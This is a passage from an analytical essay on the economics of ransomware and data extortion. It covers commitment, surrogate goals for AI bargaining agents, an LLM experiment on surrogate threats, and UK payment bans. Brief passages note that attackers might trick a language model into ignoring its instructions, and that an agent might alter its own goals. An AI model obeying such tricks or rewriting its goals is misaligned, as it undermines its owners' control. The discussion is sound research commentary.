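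Shavell and Spier find that an attacker with a buyer, by contrast, carries out the threat if the game has a known end, and the victim pays nothing. If the game has no fixed end, the victim may make a series of payments, and the prospect of more keeps the attacker from doing the harm.

For example, suppose that a gain next month is worth 90% of the same gain today. After each monthly payment, the attacker can sell the data for 20 or wait for the remaining payments, which are worth nine times the monthly amount. Just over 2.2 a month is therefore enough to stop a sale, and the defender would be willing to pay up to 10 a month to avoid losing 100. If the attacker could commit never to sell, the two sides could replace the endless monthly payments with a single one. Binding commitments would therefore help the attacker make a deal that it will keep when the data has a buyer, as well as make an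 empty threat work when there is no buyer.

An attacker without a buyer may also find a substitute for commitment. In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin (2004) find that an aggressor can win a stream of payments by visibly taking a small risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides, even though carrying out the full threat would harm it. In the running example, a 1% risk of publication costs the attacker only 0.05 on average but costs the defender 1. An attacker might take that risk to keep the payments coming, even though it would not choose to publish outright.

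Their result requires that the attacker can keep renewing the risk or divide the harm without limit. If the attacker could do the harm only a fixed number of times, the last threat would be empty, which would make the one before it empty too, and so on back to the first.

### What binding costs, and who can do it

An attacker that binds itself to a price still needs to know the victim's limit, and an overestimate does more damage to both sides because the attacker can't correct it. Suppose that 40% of defenders would lose 100 from publication and 60% would lose 30, and that the attacker can't tell them apart. If it binds itself to a price of 60, it earns 60 from each defender in the first group but loses 5 on each in the second, because it must publish when they refuse, so it averages 21 per victim. If it binds itself to 29, everyone pays and it earns 29 per victim.

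Real attackers usually seem to stay flexible. The price usually falls during the talks, so most can't have bound themselves to their opening demands. An attacker may also abandon a sincere threat once the victim refuses. Schelling notes in *The Art of Commitment* that nations have made threats in earnest and then changed their minds when the time came to carry them out.

Defenders may have better access to some commitment devices than attackers do. A company can sign an enforceable contract with a penalty for paying a ransom, like the house buyer's bet, while an extortionist can't ask a court to hold it to a threat. Schelling warns, though, that whoever is owed the penalty might agree to waive it. An attacker that persuaded them to do so could make the commitment worthless. Owing the penalty to several parties would make this harder.

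The attacker must also learn of the defender's commitment before making its own. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and lock. Without the sign, a robber might still threaten the driver. An attacker that sends the same demand to thousands of organisations may never check whether any of them has made a commitment. If publishing costs it 5, it would stop binding itself only if it thought that more than about 92% of its victims had committed to refusing. No single defender can bring that about.

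## The view that threats should be made less harmful

An attacker committed to a threat will sometimes meet a defender that refuses to pay. The attacker will then publish the data, which harms both. Some theorists doubt that anyone can reliably prevent this. They would instead change what the attacker threatens to do, so that refusing does the defender little harm.

Their main tool is the surrogate goal, an extra goal that an owner gives an agent so that attackers aim threats at something the owner doesn't care about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it and published the first account in 2017, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems.

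In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines Alice, who wants money but cares more about staying alive. Bob could extort her by threatening to kill her. Suppose she could make herself care just as strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob could then demand money by threatening to make the sphere. If Alice refused and he made it, she would be horrified but alive. People can't easily change what they care about, but a developer could build such a goal into an AI agent from the start.

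### Burning money instead of publishing data

In an extortion, the harmless act could be the attacker burning its own money. Suppose that in the stolen-data game without a buyer, the attacker has bound itself to publish unless the defender pays 60, and publishing costs the attacker 5. The defender tells its agent to treat the attacker burning 5 exactly as it would treat publication. The attacker can then threaten to burn 5 instead. Suppose also that the agent isn't sure the attacker is really bound, and pays 70% of the time under either threat.

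| | Defender, threat to publish | Attacker, threat to publish | Defender, threat to burn 5 | Attacker, threat to burn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | −60 | 60 | −60 | 60 |
| Agent refuses, attacker carries out the threat | −100 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Average | −72 | 40.5 | −42 | 40.5 |

The defender's average loss falls from 72 to 42, and the entire reduction comes from the 30% of cases in which the agent refuses. The attacker's average gain stays at 40.5.

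Baumann wants a surrogate goal that leaves threats as attractive to attackers as they were before. If the new goal made threats less profitable, attackers would want to punish anyone who adopted it, and they would do so by inflicting the real harm. If it made threats more profitable, attackers would make more of them.

The agent must also behave normally when no one is threatening it. An agent that hated burning money might waste its owner's funds on preventing fires in bank vaults. Baumann suggests either choosing a harm that almost never happens or making the goal dormant until someone issues a threat. With a dormant goal, the agent must be able to tell threats from ordinary offers of trade, which he considers difficult. He also prefers a harm that can grow without limit, because an attacker who wants to raise the stakes can then threaten to burn more money instead of also threatening something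 the owner cares about.

### Improvements that are safe however the agents bargain

A fixed price of 50 would also leave both sides better off than the gamble over publication. But an attacker that expected the agent to pay every time would hold out for 60. The surrogate goal avoids this dispute over the price. In each row of the table, neither side does worse under the threat to burn money than under the threat to publish, so the change helps whether the agent pays 70% of the time or 10%.

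*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines this property in general terms. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' instructions that is certain to leave none of their owners worse off than under the original instructions, however the agents bargain.

In the main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each lets a commission decide what to do. If both commissions send armies, each country loses 3. If only one does, its country gains 2 and the other gets nothing. If both hold back, each gains 1. The two parliaments can agree to tell their commissions to send no army and to treat competing unarmed claims as if they were as bad as war. The payoffs in the commissions' instructions are then the same as before, so if they would have gone to war, they now both make unarmed claims, which in fact gives each country 1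 instead of −3. Each parliament has to make its instruction depend on the other's, because a country that sent an army against an unarmed rival would gain 5 at the rival's expense.

The argument makes two assumptions about the agents. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games have the same structure, meaning that multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant turns one game into the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that the second assumption can fail when people respond to the labels on their options. It could easily fail for a language model too, since "I will publish your data" and "I will burn my money" are worded very differently.

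Some safe Pareto improvements require only one side to change its agent's instructions, so a defender can use them without negotiating with a criminal in advance. The defender could commit more greedily by binding its agent to refuse demands, but Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the other side may be determined to resist any commitment that hurts it, while it has no reason to resist one that doesn't.

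The agents' owners can't put probabilities on what the agents will do. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask whether two sides that can assign such probabilities would still choose safe Pareto improvements. They study programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate. Each program first works out what would happen if both sides stuck to their original strategies. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement on it, they carry out that improvement instead.

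In one example, two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing. Assistants that renegotiate can fall back on the third slot.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each side will prefer a program that renegotiates if it is certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to, and if it breaks ties in favor of renegotiating. Under similar assumptions, each side can count on at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome (one that wastes nothing). In the scheduling game that is 1 each, which is much better than no meeting. The guarantee helps little with a ransom. When the attacker has a buyer, every price from 20 to 100 is efficient, so the defender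 can count on losing no more than 100 and the attacker on getting at least 20, which is what they would get without a deal.

### Giving language models a surrogate goal

All of this assumes that an agent can learn to take a threat of a harmless act exactly as seriously as a threat of a harmful one. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this. They knew of no earlier experiment on the question.

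The researchers built 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. The company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The model had to choose between giving in and refusing, and the researchers sampled its answer 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it gave in.

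The researchers first had to adjust how the models responded to ordinary threats. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, which makes a surrogate goal trivial because the agent refuses threats against the surrogate and threats against its original goal alike. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The final instructions told the models to ignore silly threats and always give in to highly effective ones, such as a hacker's demand for $10,000 to keep customer data private. The rates at which the models paid therefore reflect these instructions and don't show what a model would do without them.

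The researchers compared three main methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to treat the burning of money like a real threat of the same cost.
- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 further on examples, so that it answered surrogate threats the way it had answered ordinary ones. The researchers trained it on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32.
- A three-step method split the task into separate conversations. The model first detected whether a text contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote that threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten text.

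The separate conversations matter because a model may be less likely to give in if its context shows that the threat is a surrogate and that no real harm will follow. In the last step of the three-step method, the context contains only an ordinary threat.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when money might burn without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5% if the model reasoned in writing first, over 10% if it didn't |
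| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The ranking in the middle column held across the models. The last column comes from 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn for some other reason, such as a bush fire. A change there means the surrogate goal affected ordinary decisions. The test also detected no change in responses to ordinary threats under fine-tuning or the three-step method, while the simple prompt did change them.

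Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on these tests, mostly because it refused to answer more often, while GPT-4 did about as well as before. But with the simple prompt, GPT-4 refused far more often when the researchers asked whether it agreed with statements about its goals and character. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that the three-step method is the best choice overall. It clearly failed only with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite threats so often that the researchers got usable answers in just 55 of the 101 scenarios.

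The paper appeared in April 2026, but the fine-tuning dates from April 2024, and the other models it names, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are from the same period. The experiment is good evidence that developers can build this behaviour, but weak evidence of how current agents would respond to threats. Newer models may not think of the idea on their own. DiGiovanni reports from experience in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that current models mostly reason poorly about these improvements, even with a lot of explanation.

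The experiment also had no attacker. Each scenario fixed the threat in advance, so the models never faced an opponent who could choose between burning money and doing real harm. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that later work could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

### Would the attacker believe it?

The attacker has to believe that the agent will pay to stop them from burning money. Baumann points out that an attacker who thinks this goal is a trick will threaten the real harm instead, which the agent still cares about, so the defender is no worse off than before. But convincing a criminal through a chat page that the goal is real would be hard, and the defender's own incentives make it harder.

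Once the attacker has switched to the harmless threat, the defender would save 60 by overruling its agent. Few managers would approve a large payment to stop a criminal from destroying his own cash. An attacker who expects a person to review the payment should therefore expect no payment for the harmless threat and keep to the real one. The surrogate goal works only if the defender has given its agent the authority to pay and can't take it back. Baumann notes that the agent may also have reason to delete the surrogate goal to avoid being threatened, or to protect it with yet another surrogate goal, so the designer must also prevent the agent from changing its goals again.

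*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards, which is a weaker requirement than showing an opponent the code. A single extortion would reveal little, because an agent that pays 70% of the time also refuses 30% of the time, so one refusal doesn't prove that its owner interfered. An attacker who met the same agent at many companies could learn more by counting how often it refused.

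A defender can also spoil the arrangement before the talks begin. Since a refusal no longer harms it, it will be tempted to make its agent tougher. If the agent paid only 30% of the time, the harmless threat would earn the attacker 14.5 on average, and an attacker that still expected 40.5 from threatening to publish would go back to that threat. DiGiovanni describes this as a kind of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone has softened the consequences. The other side will accept an improvement only if doing so doesn't lead to tougher bargaining. This is one reason some researchers think an agent should adopt its surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitment.

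### Would the attacker prefer it?

In the example, the attacker loses 5 whether it burns money or publishes, so it has no reason to switch to the harmless threat. DiGiovanni suggests making that threat slightly cheaper. If the defender's agent responded to a threat to burn 4 as it does to a threat to publish, the attacker would average 40.8 instead of 40.5, and the defender would still lose only 42.

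To set this discount, the defender has to know what publishing would cost the attacker. In the model in *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019), only the attacker knows how much each threat would cost to carry out, including the effects on its reputation and the reactions of third parties. If publishing really costs only 1, the attacker averages 41.7 by threatening to publish, and burning 4 is no longer attractive. Publishing may even benefit a gang that wants to frighten later victims, who would learn little from hearing that it had burned money.

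Other people's interests can also give the attacker a reason to prefer the real threat. In Baumann's example, the victim's relatives also want her to live. If only she fears the platinum sphere, threatening her with it won't put pressure on her family the way a death threat would. Similarly, patients have a stake in the negotiation when their medical records are stolen. If the attacker threatened to burn money instead, it would lose any pressure the patients put on the hospital.

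The idea works least well when the attacker has a buyer for the data. If the agent refuses 30% of the time, an attacker who then sells the data for 20 averages 48. If it burned 5 instead of selling, its average would fall to 40.5, so it would need compensation to switch. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let players commit to burning money, paying each other or making deals with outsiders such as insurers. In randomly generated games, these options made safe Pareto improvements available much more often, and payments between the players helped especially.

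In the stolen-data example, the defender could promise to pay the attacker 20 for not selling the data whenever the defender's agent refuses to pay 60. The agent would have to keep bargaining as though a refusal led to a sale. The attacker would still average 48, and the defender's average loss would fall from 72 to 48. But the attacker could take the 20 and sell the data anyway.

Locked files raise a different difficulty because the harm has already begun when the talks start. To replace that harm with a harmless threat, the attacker would have to unlock the files first and then demand 60 to refrain from burning money. If the defender's managers could still step in, the attacker would have given up its leverage for nothing.

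Even when the attacker cooperates fully, the agent pays as often as before. Baumann accepts that a surrogate goal doesn't stop extortionists from gaining resources, and possibly power, at their victims' expense. The attacker's average income is still 40.5, so breaking into the next company is just as profitable. If the attacker had no buyer, a defender that could visibly commit to refusing before the attacker made its threat would lose nothing, compared with 42 under the surrogate goal. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first and then committing to refuse, so that an attacker who wanted to punish the refusal would aim at the harmless target.

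## The view that the defender should never pay

Those who say the defender should never pay mainly worry about the attacker's income, which a surrogate goal doesn't reduce. Even a payment that completely solves the victim's problem gives the attacker money for more break-ins and evidence that break-ins are profitable.

In early 2021, for example, the ransomware gang CL0P exploited a flaw in a widely used file-transfer product and stole data from more than 100 organisations, without encrypting anything. *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), by Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to extortion, estimates that close to 25% of the victims paid and that the gang probably earned tens of millions of dollars. It adds that the means of exploiting the flaw reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. On these figures, one average ransom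 would have covered that cost. CL0P ran its fifth campaign of this kind in late 2025.

### Two meanings of cooperation

In most of the models so far, two agents cooperate when they reach and keep a deal that both prefer to no deal. In everyday use, a cooperative outcome is one that is good for the people it affects. An extortion payment can be cooperative in the first sense but not the second. At a price of 60, the attacker and the defender each gain 40. In a model of a single negotiation, this is a complete success because the model leaves out later victims.

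Suppose the payment leads to two more attacks on other organisations, each of which pays 60. The first defender has saved 40, but the others have lost 120. When a deal imposes a loss on outsiders, economists call that loss an external cost. Victims as a group are worse off whenever a payment causes more than two-thirds of an extra attack on average, because two-thirds of 60 is 40, the amount the first defender saved. Nobody knows how many attacks a typical payment causes.

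Better negotiators could therefore make the wider problem worse. If they raised the share of talks that end in a deal from 70% to 90%, with the price still at 60, the attacker's average ransom per victim would rise from 42 to 54.

### A pledge that attackers may not believe

Governments have long made the same argument about terrorism. Neumann's *Negotiating With Terrorists* summarises their view that democracies must not reward violence and that talks set a dangerous precedent, but points out that democratic governments often negotiate anyway. Britain kept a secret channel to the Irish Republican Army open even after the group fired mortars at Downing Street in 1991.

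Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to ask when a government would want to bind itself in advance never to negotiate. As Sandler and Arce (2003) describe the game in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government first decides how much to spend on making hostage-taking fail. The terrorists then consider their chances of seizing hostages and of winning concessions, and attack if they expect to gain. If they take hostages, the government gives in or holds out. It can't know beforehand how much it will lose by holding out, because that depends on who the hostages are.

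The same steps apply to an attacker who locks files and has nothing to sell. Suppose a successful break-in costs the attacker 15 on average, including failed attempts. The attacker earns 60 if the defender pays and nothing if it refuses, so an attack is worthwhile only if the chance of payment is above 25%. A pledge never to pay will stop this attacker if the attacker believes it.

But suppose that refusing would cost the defender 100 after three break-ins in ten and only 30 after the others. The defender may sincerely intend never to pay, but once it faces a loss of 100, it saves 40 by paying 60. An attacker who foresees this expects to earn 60 in three cases out of ten, or 18 on average. That is more than 15, so the attacker goes ahead despite the pledge. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the best plan before the attack is no longer the best choice after it.

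A pledge can also fail even when attackers believe it. Sandler and Arce note that the argument for refusing assumes that terrorists gain only if they win concessions, but that a fanatical group may value the publicity even if it wins nothing. Similarly, a cyber extortionist who can sell a copy of the stolen data for 20 covers the break-in cost of 15 even if nobody pays a ransom. If better security doubled that cost to 30, a believable pledge would deter this attacker too.

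Governments that promised never to give in have broken their word. Sandler and Arce cite the Reagan administration, which traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel, which was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren seized at Maalot in 1974.

### How many attacks a refusal must prevent

If refusing costs the defender 100 in one attack and paying costs 60, refusing costs 40 more. But if refusing prevents just one later attack in which the defender would have paid another 60, the defender comes out 20 ahead.

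A reputation for refusing may only reduce the number of later attacks. Let *n* be the number a defender can expect if it always pays, and *m* the number if it always refuses. Counting the current attack, paying costs 60(1 + *n*) and refusing costs 100(1 + *m*). Refusing is therefore cheaper if

*m* < 0.6*n* − 0.4

If a defender would otherwise face five more attacks, refusing to pay is worthwhile only if it reduces them to fewer than 2.6 on average. If the defender would face only one more, refusing must reduce that to less than 0.2. If it would expect less than two-thirds of an attack, refusing isn't worthwhile even if it prevents every later attack.

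A lower ransom makes refusing harder to justify. Over a long series of attacks, a policy of refusing is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 40% of them when the ransom is 60, but more than 70% when it is 30. Attackers could therefore weaken such policies by offering discounts. Attackers who break their promises make refusing easier to justify, because a defender who doubts that paying will prevent the harm gives up less by refusing.

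Most victims can't expect to gain much from their own refusal. Suppose an attacker picks its victims from 1,000 similar organisations without knowing which of them would pay. If one refusal prevents two attacks by making this business less attractive, it saves the group 120. But refusing costs the victim an extra 40, and its own share of the saving is only 0.12. Its refusal would have to prevent about 667 attacks for it to break even. Each victim therefore pays, although each refusal would leave the group as a whole 80 better off.

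An organisation that bears many victims' losses has a better reason to refuse to pay. An insurer covering more than a third of the group would recover more than 40 from each refusal. A company that supplies negotiating software to many defenders could also set the same rule for all of them, though any client under attack would want an exception.

### An agent that cannot pay

A defender might make its pledge more believable by giving its agent no authority to pay. The agent could answer messages and ask for proof of what the attacker holds, but it would have no access to money. This is safer than giving the agent access to money and telling it not to pay, because an attacker might trick a language model into ignoring its instructions. As in the commitment-order game, the restriction works only if the attacker learns of it before binding itself to a threat.

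The owner can still break the pledge never to pay. After the break-in, a manager can save 40 by taking over the chat and paying, and an attacker who expects this will wait for the manager. Sandler and Arce argue that a government can bind itself to such a pledge only through something like a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment for giving in. A company would need a similar restriction on its managers.

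A fine for paying must be large to have this effect. If the ransom is 60, a fine of just over 40 makes refusing cheaper than paying. But the attacker can then lower the ransom, because the defender would still pay up to about 59. An attacker with a buyer will accept any ransom above 20, so the fine must be at least 80 to prevent every deal. If the attacker has only locked the files and has nothing to sell, the fine must be close to 100. If the authorities discover only half of all payments, these fines must be twice as large.

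### Payment bans

Britain plans to introduce a penalty of this kind. On 3 December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) announced a ban on ransom payments by public bodies, including hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. The ban is not yet law, but the government intends to include it in the National Security Bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* reports that the government gave no timetable and did not explain how it would enforce the ban.

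Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* reports that organisations that break the ban could face fines, and that the rules should also cover data theft without encryption. Other businesses could still pay, because the government considers a wider ban disproportionate. Medium and large organisations would have to report an attack within 72 hours. The government had earlier proposed that victims outside the ban should give notice before paying, so that officials could block payments that broke sanctions law. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, found no mention of that scheme in the new plan.

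A ban can deter attackers only if they know whom it covers. They can easily recognise a hospital or a school, but for security reasons the government won't publish a full list of critical infrastructure operators. Martin reports that a government spokesperson did not respond when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim may pay.

There is little evidence from earlier bans. CPO Magazine's *UK Preparing Ban on Ransomware Payments for Public Sector* says that restrictions are common for government agencies around the world but still fairly rare for local government and the wider public sector. Many British central government departments are already banned from paying. Even so, Mondaq's *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting* calls the idea that a ban makes targets less attractive "untested".

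North Carolina also forbids its public bodies to pay. DCOD's Swiss report *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026) credits the bans in North Carolina and Britain with encouraging organisations to refuse openly. But Britain's wider ban was only a proposal at the time, and an increase in open refusals doesn't mean there are fewer attacks.

A ban may help more by giving organisations a reason to prepare. Suppose a backup would cut a defender's loss without a deal from 100 to 30. If payment is allowed, the backup lowers the midpoint price from 60 to 25, saving the defender 35. If payment is banned, the backup saves the defender 70. Jen Ellis, a member of the Ransomware Task Force, told the BBC that a ban could encourage organisations to become more resilient, but she doubted that it would stop attacks unless it were much broader.

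### Payments and attacks that move elsewhere

Critics of the British plan worry that attackers will turn to companies that can still pay. Airport security had a similar effect. Sandler and Arce report that when airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, terrorists immediately switched from hijackings to kidnappings. They also describe how countries can overspend on protection because each tries to push attacks onto the others.

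Another objection is that attackers hardly choose their targets. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) describes a workshop that the defence think tank RUSI held in early 2025 for 38 people, mostly senior industry figures. Some of them expected little effect on attacks because most attackers are opportunistic and British victims probably make up less than 10% of victims worldwide. If the true share were 5% and every British victim refused to pay, the attackers' average income per victim would fall by about 5%.

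These two objections can't both apply to the same attacker. Someone who attacks whatever network is open won't be deterred by a ban, but won't switch to private companies because of it either. An attacker who researches its victims might switch. Which objection matters more depends on how many attackers select their targets, and AI could increase that number by making it cheaper to research potential victims.

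Victims may also pay in secret. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that leaked chats from the group, which steals data from law firms, identified several victims that had paid to keep their breaches private. A victim may not know that someone has paid on its behalf. *UK confirms ransomware payment ban, trims reporting rules* (Delgado, 2026) links to a report that prosecutors have charged the head of a Florida recovery firm with fraud. They allege that he claimed to have his own decryption tools while secretly paying the ransoms.

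A ban on paying would make secrecy more valuable, but it would also make a secret payment riskier, because the attacker would hold proof that the victim had broken the law and could use it to make a second demand. A victim who foresees this has another reason not to pay.

### Harm to people outside the negotiation

Refusing to pay can also harm people outside the negotiation. The state government of Berlin publicly refused to pay the Rhysida gang the roughly $2.3 million it demanded, and the gang then published more than 5 terabytes of stolen data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026), this included citizens' personal information. The citizens had no say in the decision, and neither would patients whose hospital refused to pay for a decryption key and had to cancel their treatment.

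Suppose that refusing to pay a ransom of 60 would cause losses of 100 to a hospital and 50 to its patients, while paying would prevent both. Refusing then causes 90 more in total losses than paying. If each later attack would cost its victim a ransom of 60, refusing must prevent more than 1.5 attacks to reduce total losses, compared with two-thirds of an attack when no patients are at risk. The case for refusing is therefore weakest for the hospitals that the British ban would cover, unless the ban keeps attackers away from them.

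Paying may not protect third parties either. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a South African technology company paid the Gentlemen gang to delete stolen data, but the gang later began listing the company's clients on its leak site to extort them too.

### Fewer payments and more attacks

Most victims now refuse to pay. Nearly 80% of the incidents that Coveware handled in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment. One of its specialists told ASCII.jp that 19% of its clients paid in the previous quarter, a record low. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) gives a figure of 15% for those who faced only data theft. About three-quarters of the cases that quarter involved organisations with 11 to 10,000 employees, and all of these victims had sought professional help.

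Payment rates differ in other samples but have also declined. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that 28% of victims paid in 2025, as Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports. DCOD cites an analysis by Ransomnews of 1,748 victims whose decisions became public between 2018 and August 2026. Of these, 244 (14%) had paid, and the rate was just under 9% in the first eight months of 2026. The analysis probably underestimates the rate among all victims, because those who pay have more reason to keep quiet.

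Coveware attributes refusals to better recovery and to the weakness of a deletion promise that nobody can verify. A victim in that position may refuse simply because paying is a bad deal for it, so the decline doesn't mean that victims are making sacrifices for one another. More victims pay when attackers can still impose a heavy loss. DCOD reports that nearly 19% of the publicly known victims of the Akira gang paid, and that this gang concentrates on locking the systems of mid-sized companies.

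Attacks have increased as payment rates have fallen. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, although the victims had confirmed only 247 of them. Gangs usually name victims who haven't paid, so more refusals would raise this count even if the number of attacks stayed the same. But the effect is small. TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* gives Coveware's payment rate for the third quarter of 2025 as 23%, and a fall from there to about 20% would raise the count by only about 4%.

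The increase may also have other causes. The security company Nord Security, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026), cites a recovery after police action against large gangs, rivalry between the two biggest groups, and the speed of stealing data without encrypting it.

Still, an attacker could respond to refusals by attacking more often. If a break-in costs 15 and a payment brings in 60, the average profit per victim is 15 when half of victims pay and 3 when 30% do. The attacker then needs five times as many victims to earn the same total, and would stop only when fewer than 25% paid. If automation reduced the cost of a break-in to 3, attacks would remain profitable as long as more than 5% paid. Widespread refusal may therefore increase the number of attacks before it makes them unprofitable.

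Uren (2026), in *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*, describes how gangs are using AI to make up for lower payment rates. INC and Lynx use it to break into more organisations. FulcrumSec uses it to analyse stolen files and to write reports for journalists, which puts more pressure on each victim. If that pressure raised the loss to a defender who refuses from 100 to 150 while the ransom stayed at 60, a policy of refusing would have to prevent more than 60% of attacks, instead of 40%, to leave the defender better off than paying.

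## Are threats carried out and promises kept?

Under the credibility condition from the case for breakdown, a defender with 100 at stake should pay no more than 100(*p* + *q* − 1), where *p* is the chance of harm after a refusal and *q* is the chance that paying prevents it. The argument that agents will settle depends on both probabilities being high. Those who expect talks to fail doubt that criminals, or their software, can make *q* high enough. Real cases provide a rough estimate of *q* for locked files but much less information about *q* for stolen data.

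### Which victims end up paying

Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025), in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, combined police reports with the files of an incident-response firm. After removing duplicates, failed attacks and attacks on individuals, they had 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and the start of 2023. They also collected 237 negotiation transcripts, involving 23 ransomware groups, from a public website. They divide each case into six stages:

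1. The attacker invites the victim to negotiate or sets a fixed price.
2. The victim replies or stays silent.
3. The attacker offers a discount or holds to its demand.
4. The attacker decides how large the discount will be.
5. The victim pays or refuses.
6. After a payment, the attacker keeps the deal or asks for more.

Of the 481 victims, 119 (about 25%) paid. Victims paid more often when the attacker opened with a high demand and later lowered it than when the attacker set a low fixed price, and they seldom paid fixed prices below €10,000. Meurs and colleagues attribute this to differences in which victims reach each stage. Attackers haggle mainly with victims who look valuable, because haggling takes time, and victims with a good alternative to paying tend not to reply. Those who get as far as a discount are therefore already the most likely to pay, and the high demand may not be what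 persuades them. If software makes haggling almost effortless, attackers will have less reason to offer small victims a fixed price.

Meurs and colleagues also suggest that a high first demand makes the final price feel like a bargain. This is a guess, because they didn't study the messages between the two sides. In their data, larger discounts didn't go with more payments. Victims paid in 14 of the 16 cases with a discount of up to 25%, but in only 10 of the 17 with a discount above 75%. Attackers may offer the largest discounts to the most reluctant victims.

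In the transcripts, no victim who exchanged ten or fewer messages paid, while about 45% of those who exchanged more than 50 did. Yet in the police and company files, talks that lasted more days ended in payment less often. Both can be true if victims who intend to pay write often and those who are stalling take days to reply.

Victims whose backups worked fully were much less likely to negotiate, receive a discount or pay. Partial or ruined backups made no clear difference to any of these. Meurs and colleagues had expected well-prepared victims to win discounts more often because they can hold out, much as a backup lowers the price in Nash's solution. They found the opposite, probably because most of these victims never negotiated. Good backups seem to have helped these victims avoid a deal more than get a cheaper one.

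### What happened after they paid

Meurs and colleagues then went through the records of the 119 victims who paid, looking for trouble afterwards.

| Problem after payment | Victims, out of 119 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No key arrived | 3 | 2.5% |
| The key came late, worked only in part or didn't work at first | 8 | 6.7% |
| The attacker demanded more money | At least 9 | 7.6% |

Some victims may appear in more than one row, so at most 20 of the 119 (17%) had a recorded problem. In the three cases with no key, the attacker broke off contact as soon as the money arrived.

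Another of the cases shows how concern for reputation can lead an attacker to keep its promise. In 2020 a manufacturer bargained a demand of €38,000 down to €22,000, paid, and received only one of the three keys it needed. (The paper alters all such sums slightly to protect the victims.) The manufacturer warned that this would badly damage the attacker's reputation, and the attacker handed over the other two keys without another payment.

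Reputation didn't deter one attacker from demanding more money after an organisation paid €10,000 in 2021. The attacker claimed that the price had been €10,000 per server and demanded about €1.3 million. The organisation had no backups, but it refused to pay again and spent between €2.5 million and €3.5 million on recovery. Victims who faced a second demand almost never had a usable backup, so they were as dependent on the attacker as they had been before paying.

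Paying a ransom doesn't seem to have led to a quick second attack. Seventeen of the 481 organisations (3.5%) suffered another ransomware incident, but none that had paid the first time was hit again within a year. Meurs and colleagues conclude that attackers mostly honour their agreements.

That conclusion fits their data, but the data have gaps. Victims don't always report what happened after they paid, so the researchers treat their counts of failed keys as minimums. Only one of them could read the confidential files, which makes the classification hard to check. With three cases of a missing key, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 7%. The transcripts are a convenience sample and come mostly from prominent gangs. The incidents end in early 2023, before language models ran attacks.

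The study doesn't cover whether attackers deleted stolen data. None of the second demands in the files concerned data that an attacker had failed to delete, but a victim couldn't detect a copy the attacker secretly kept.

### The copies that LockBit kept

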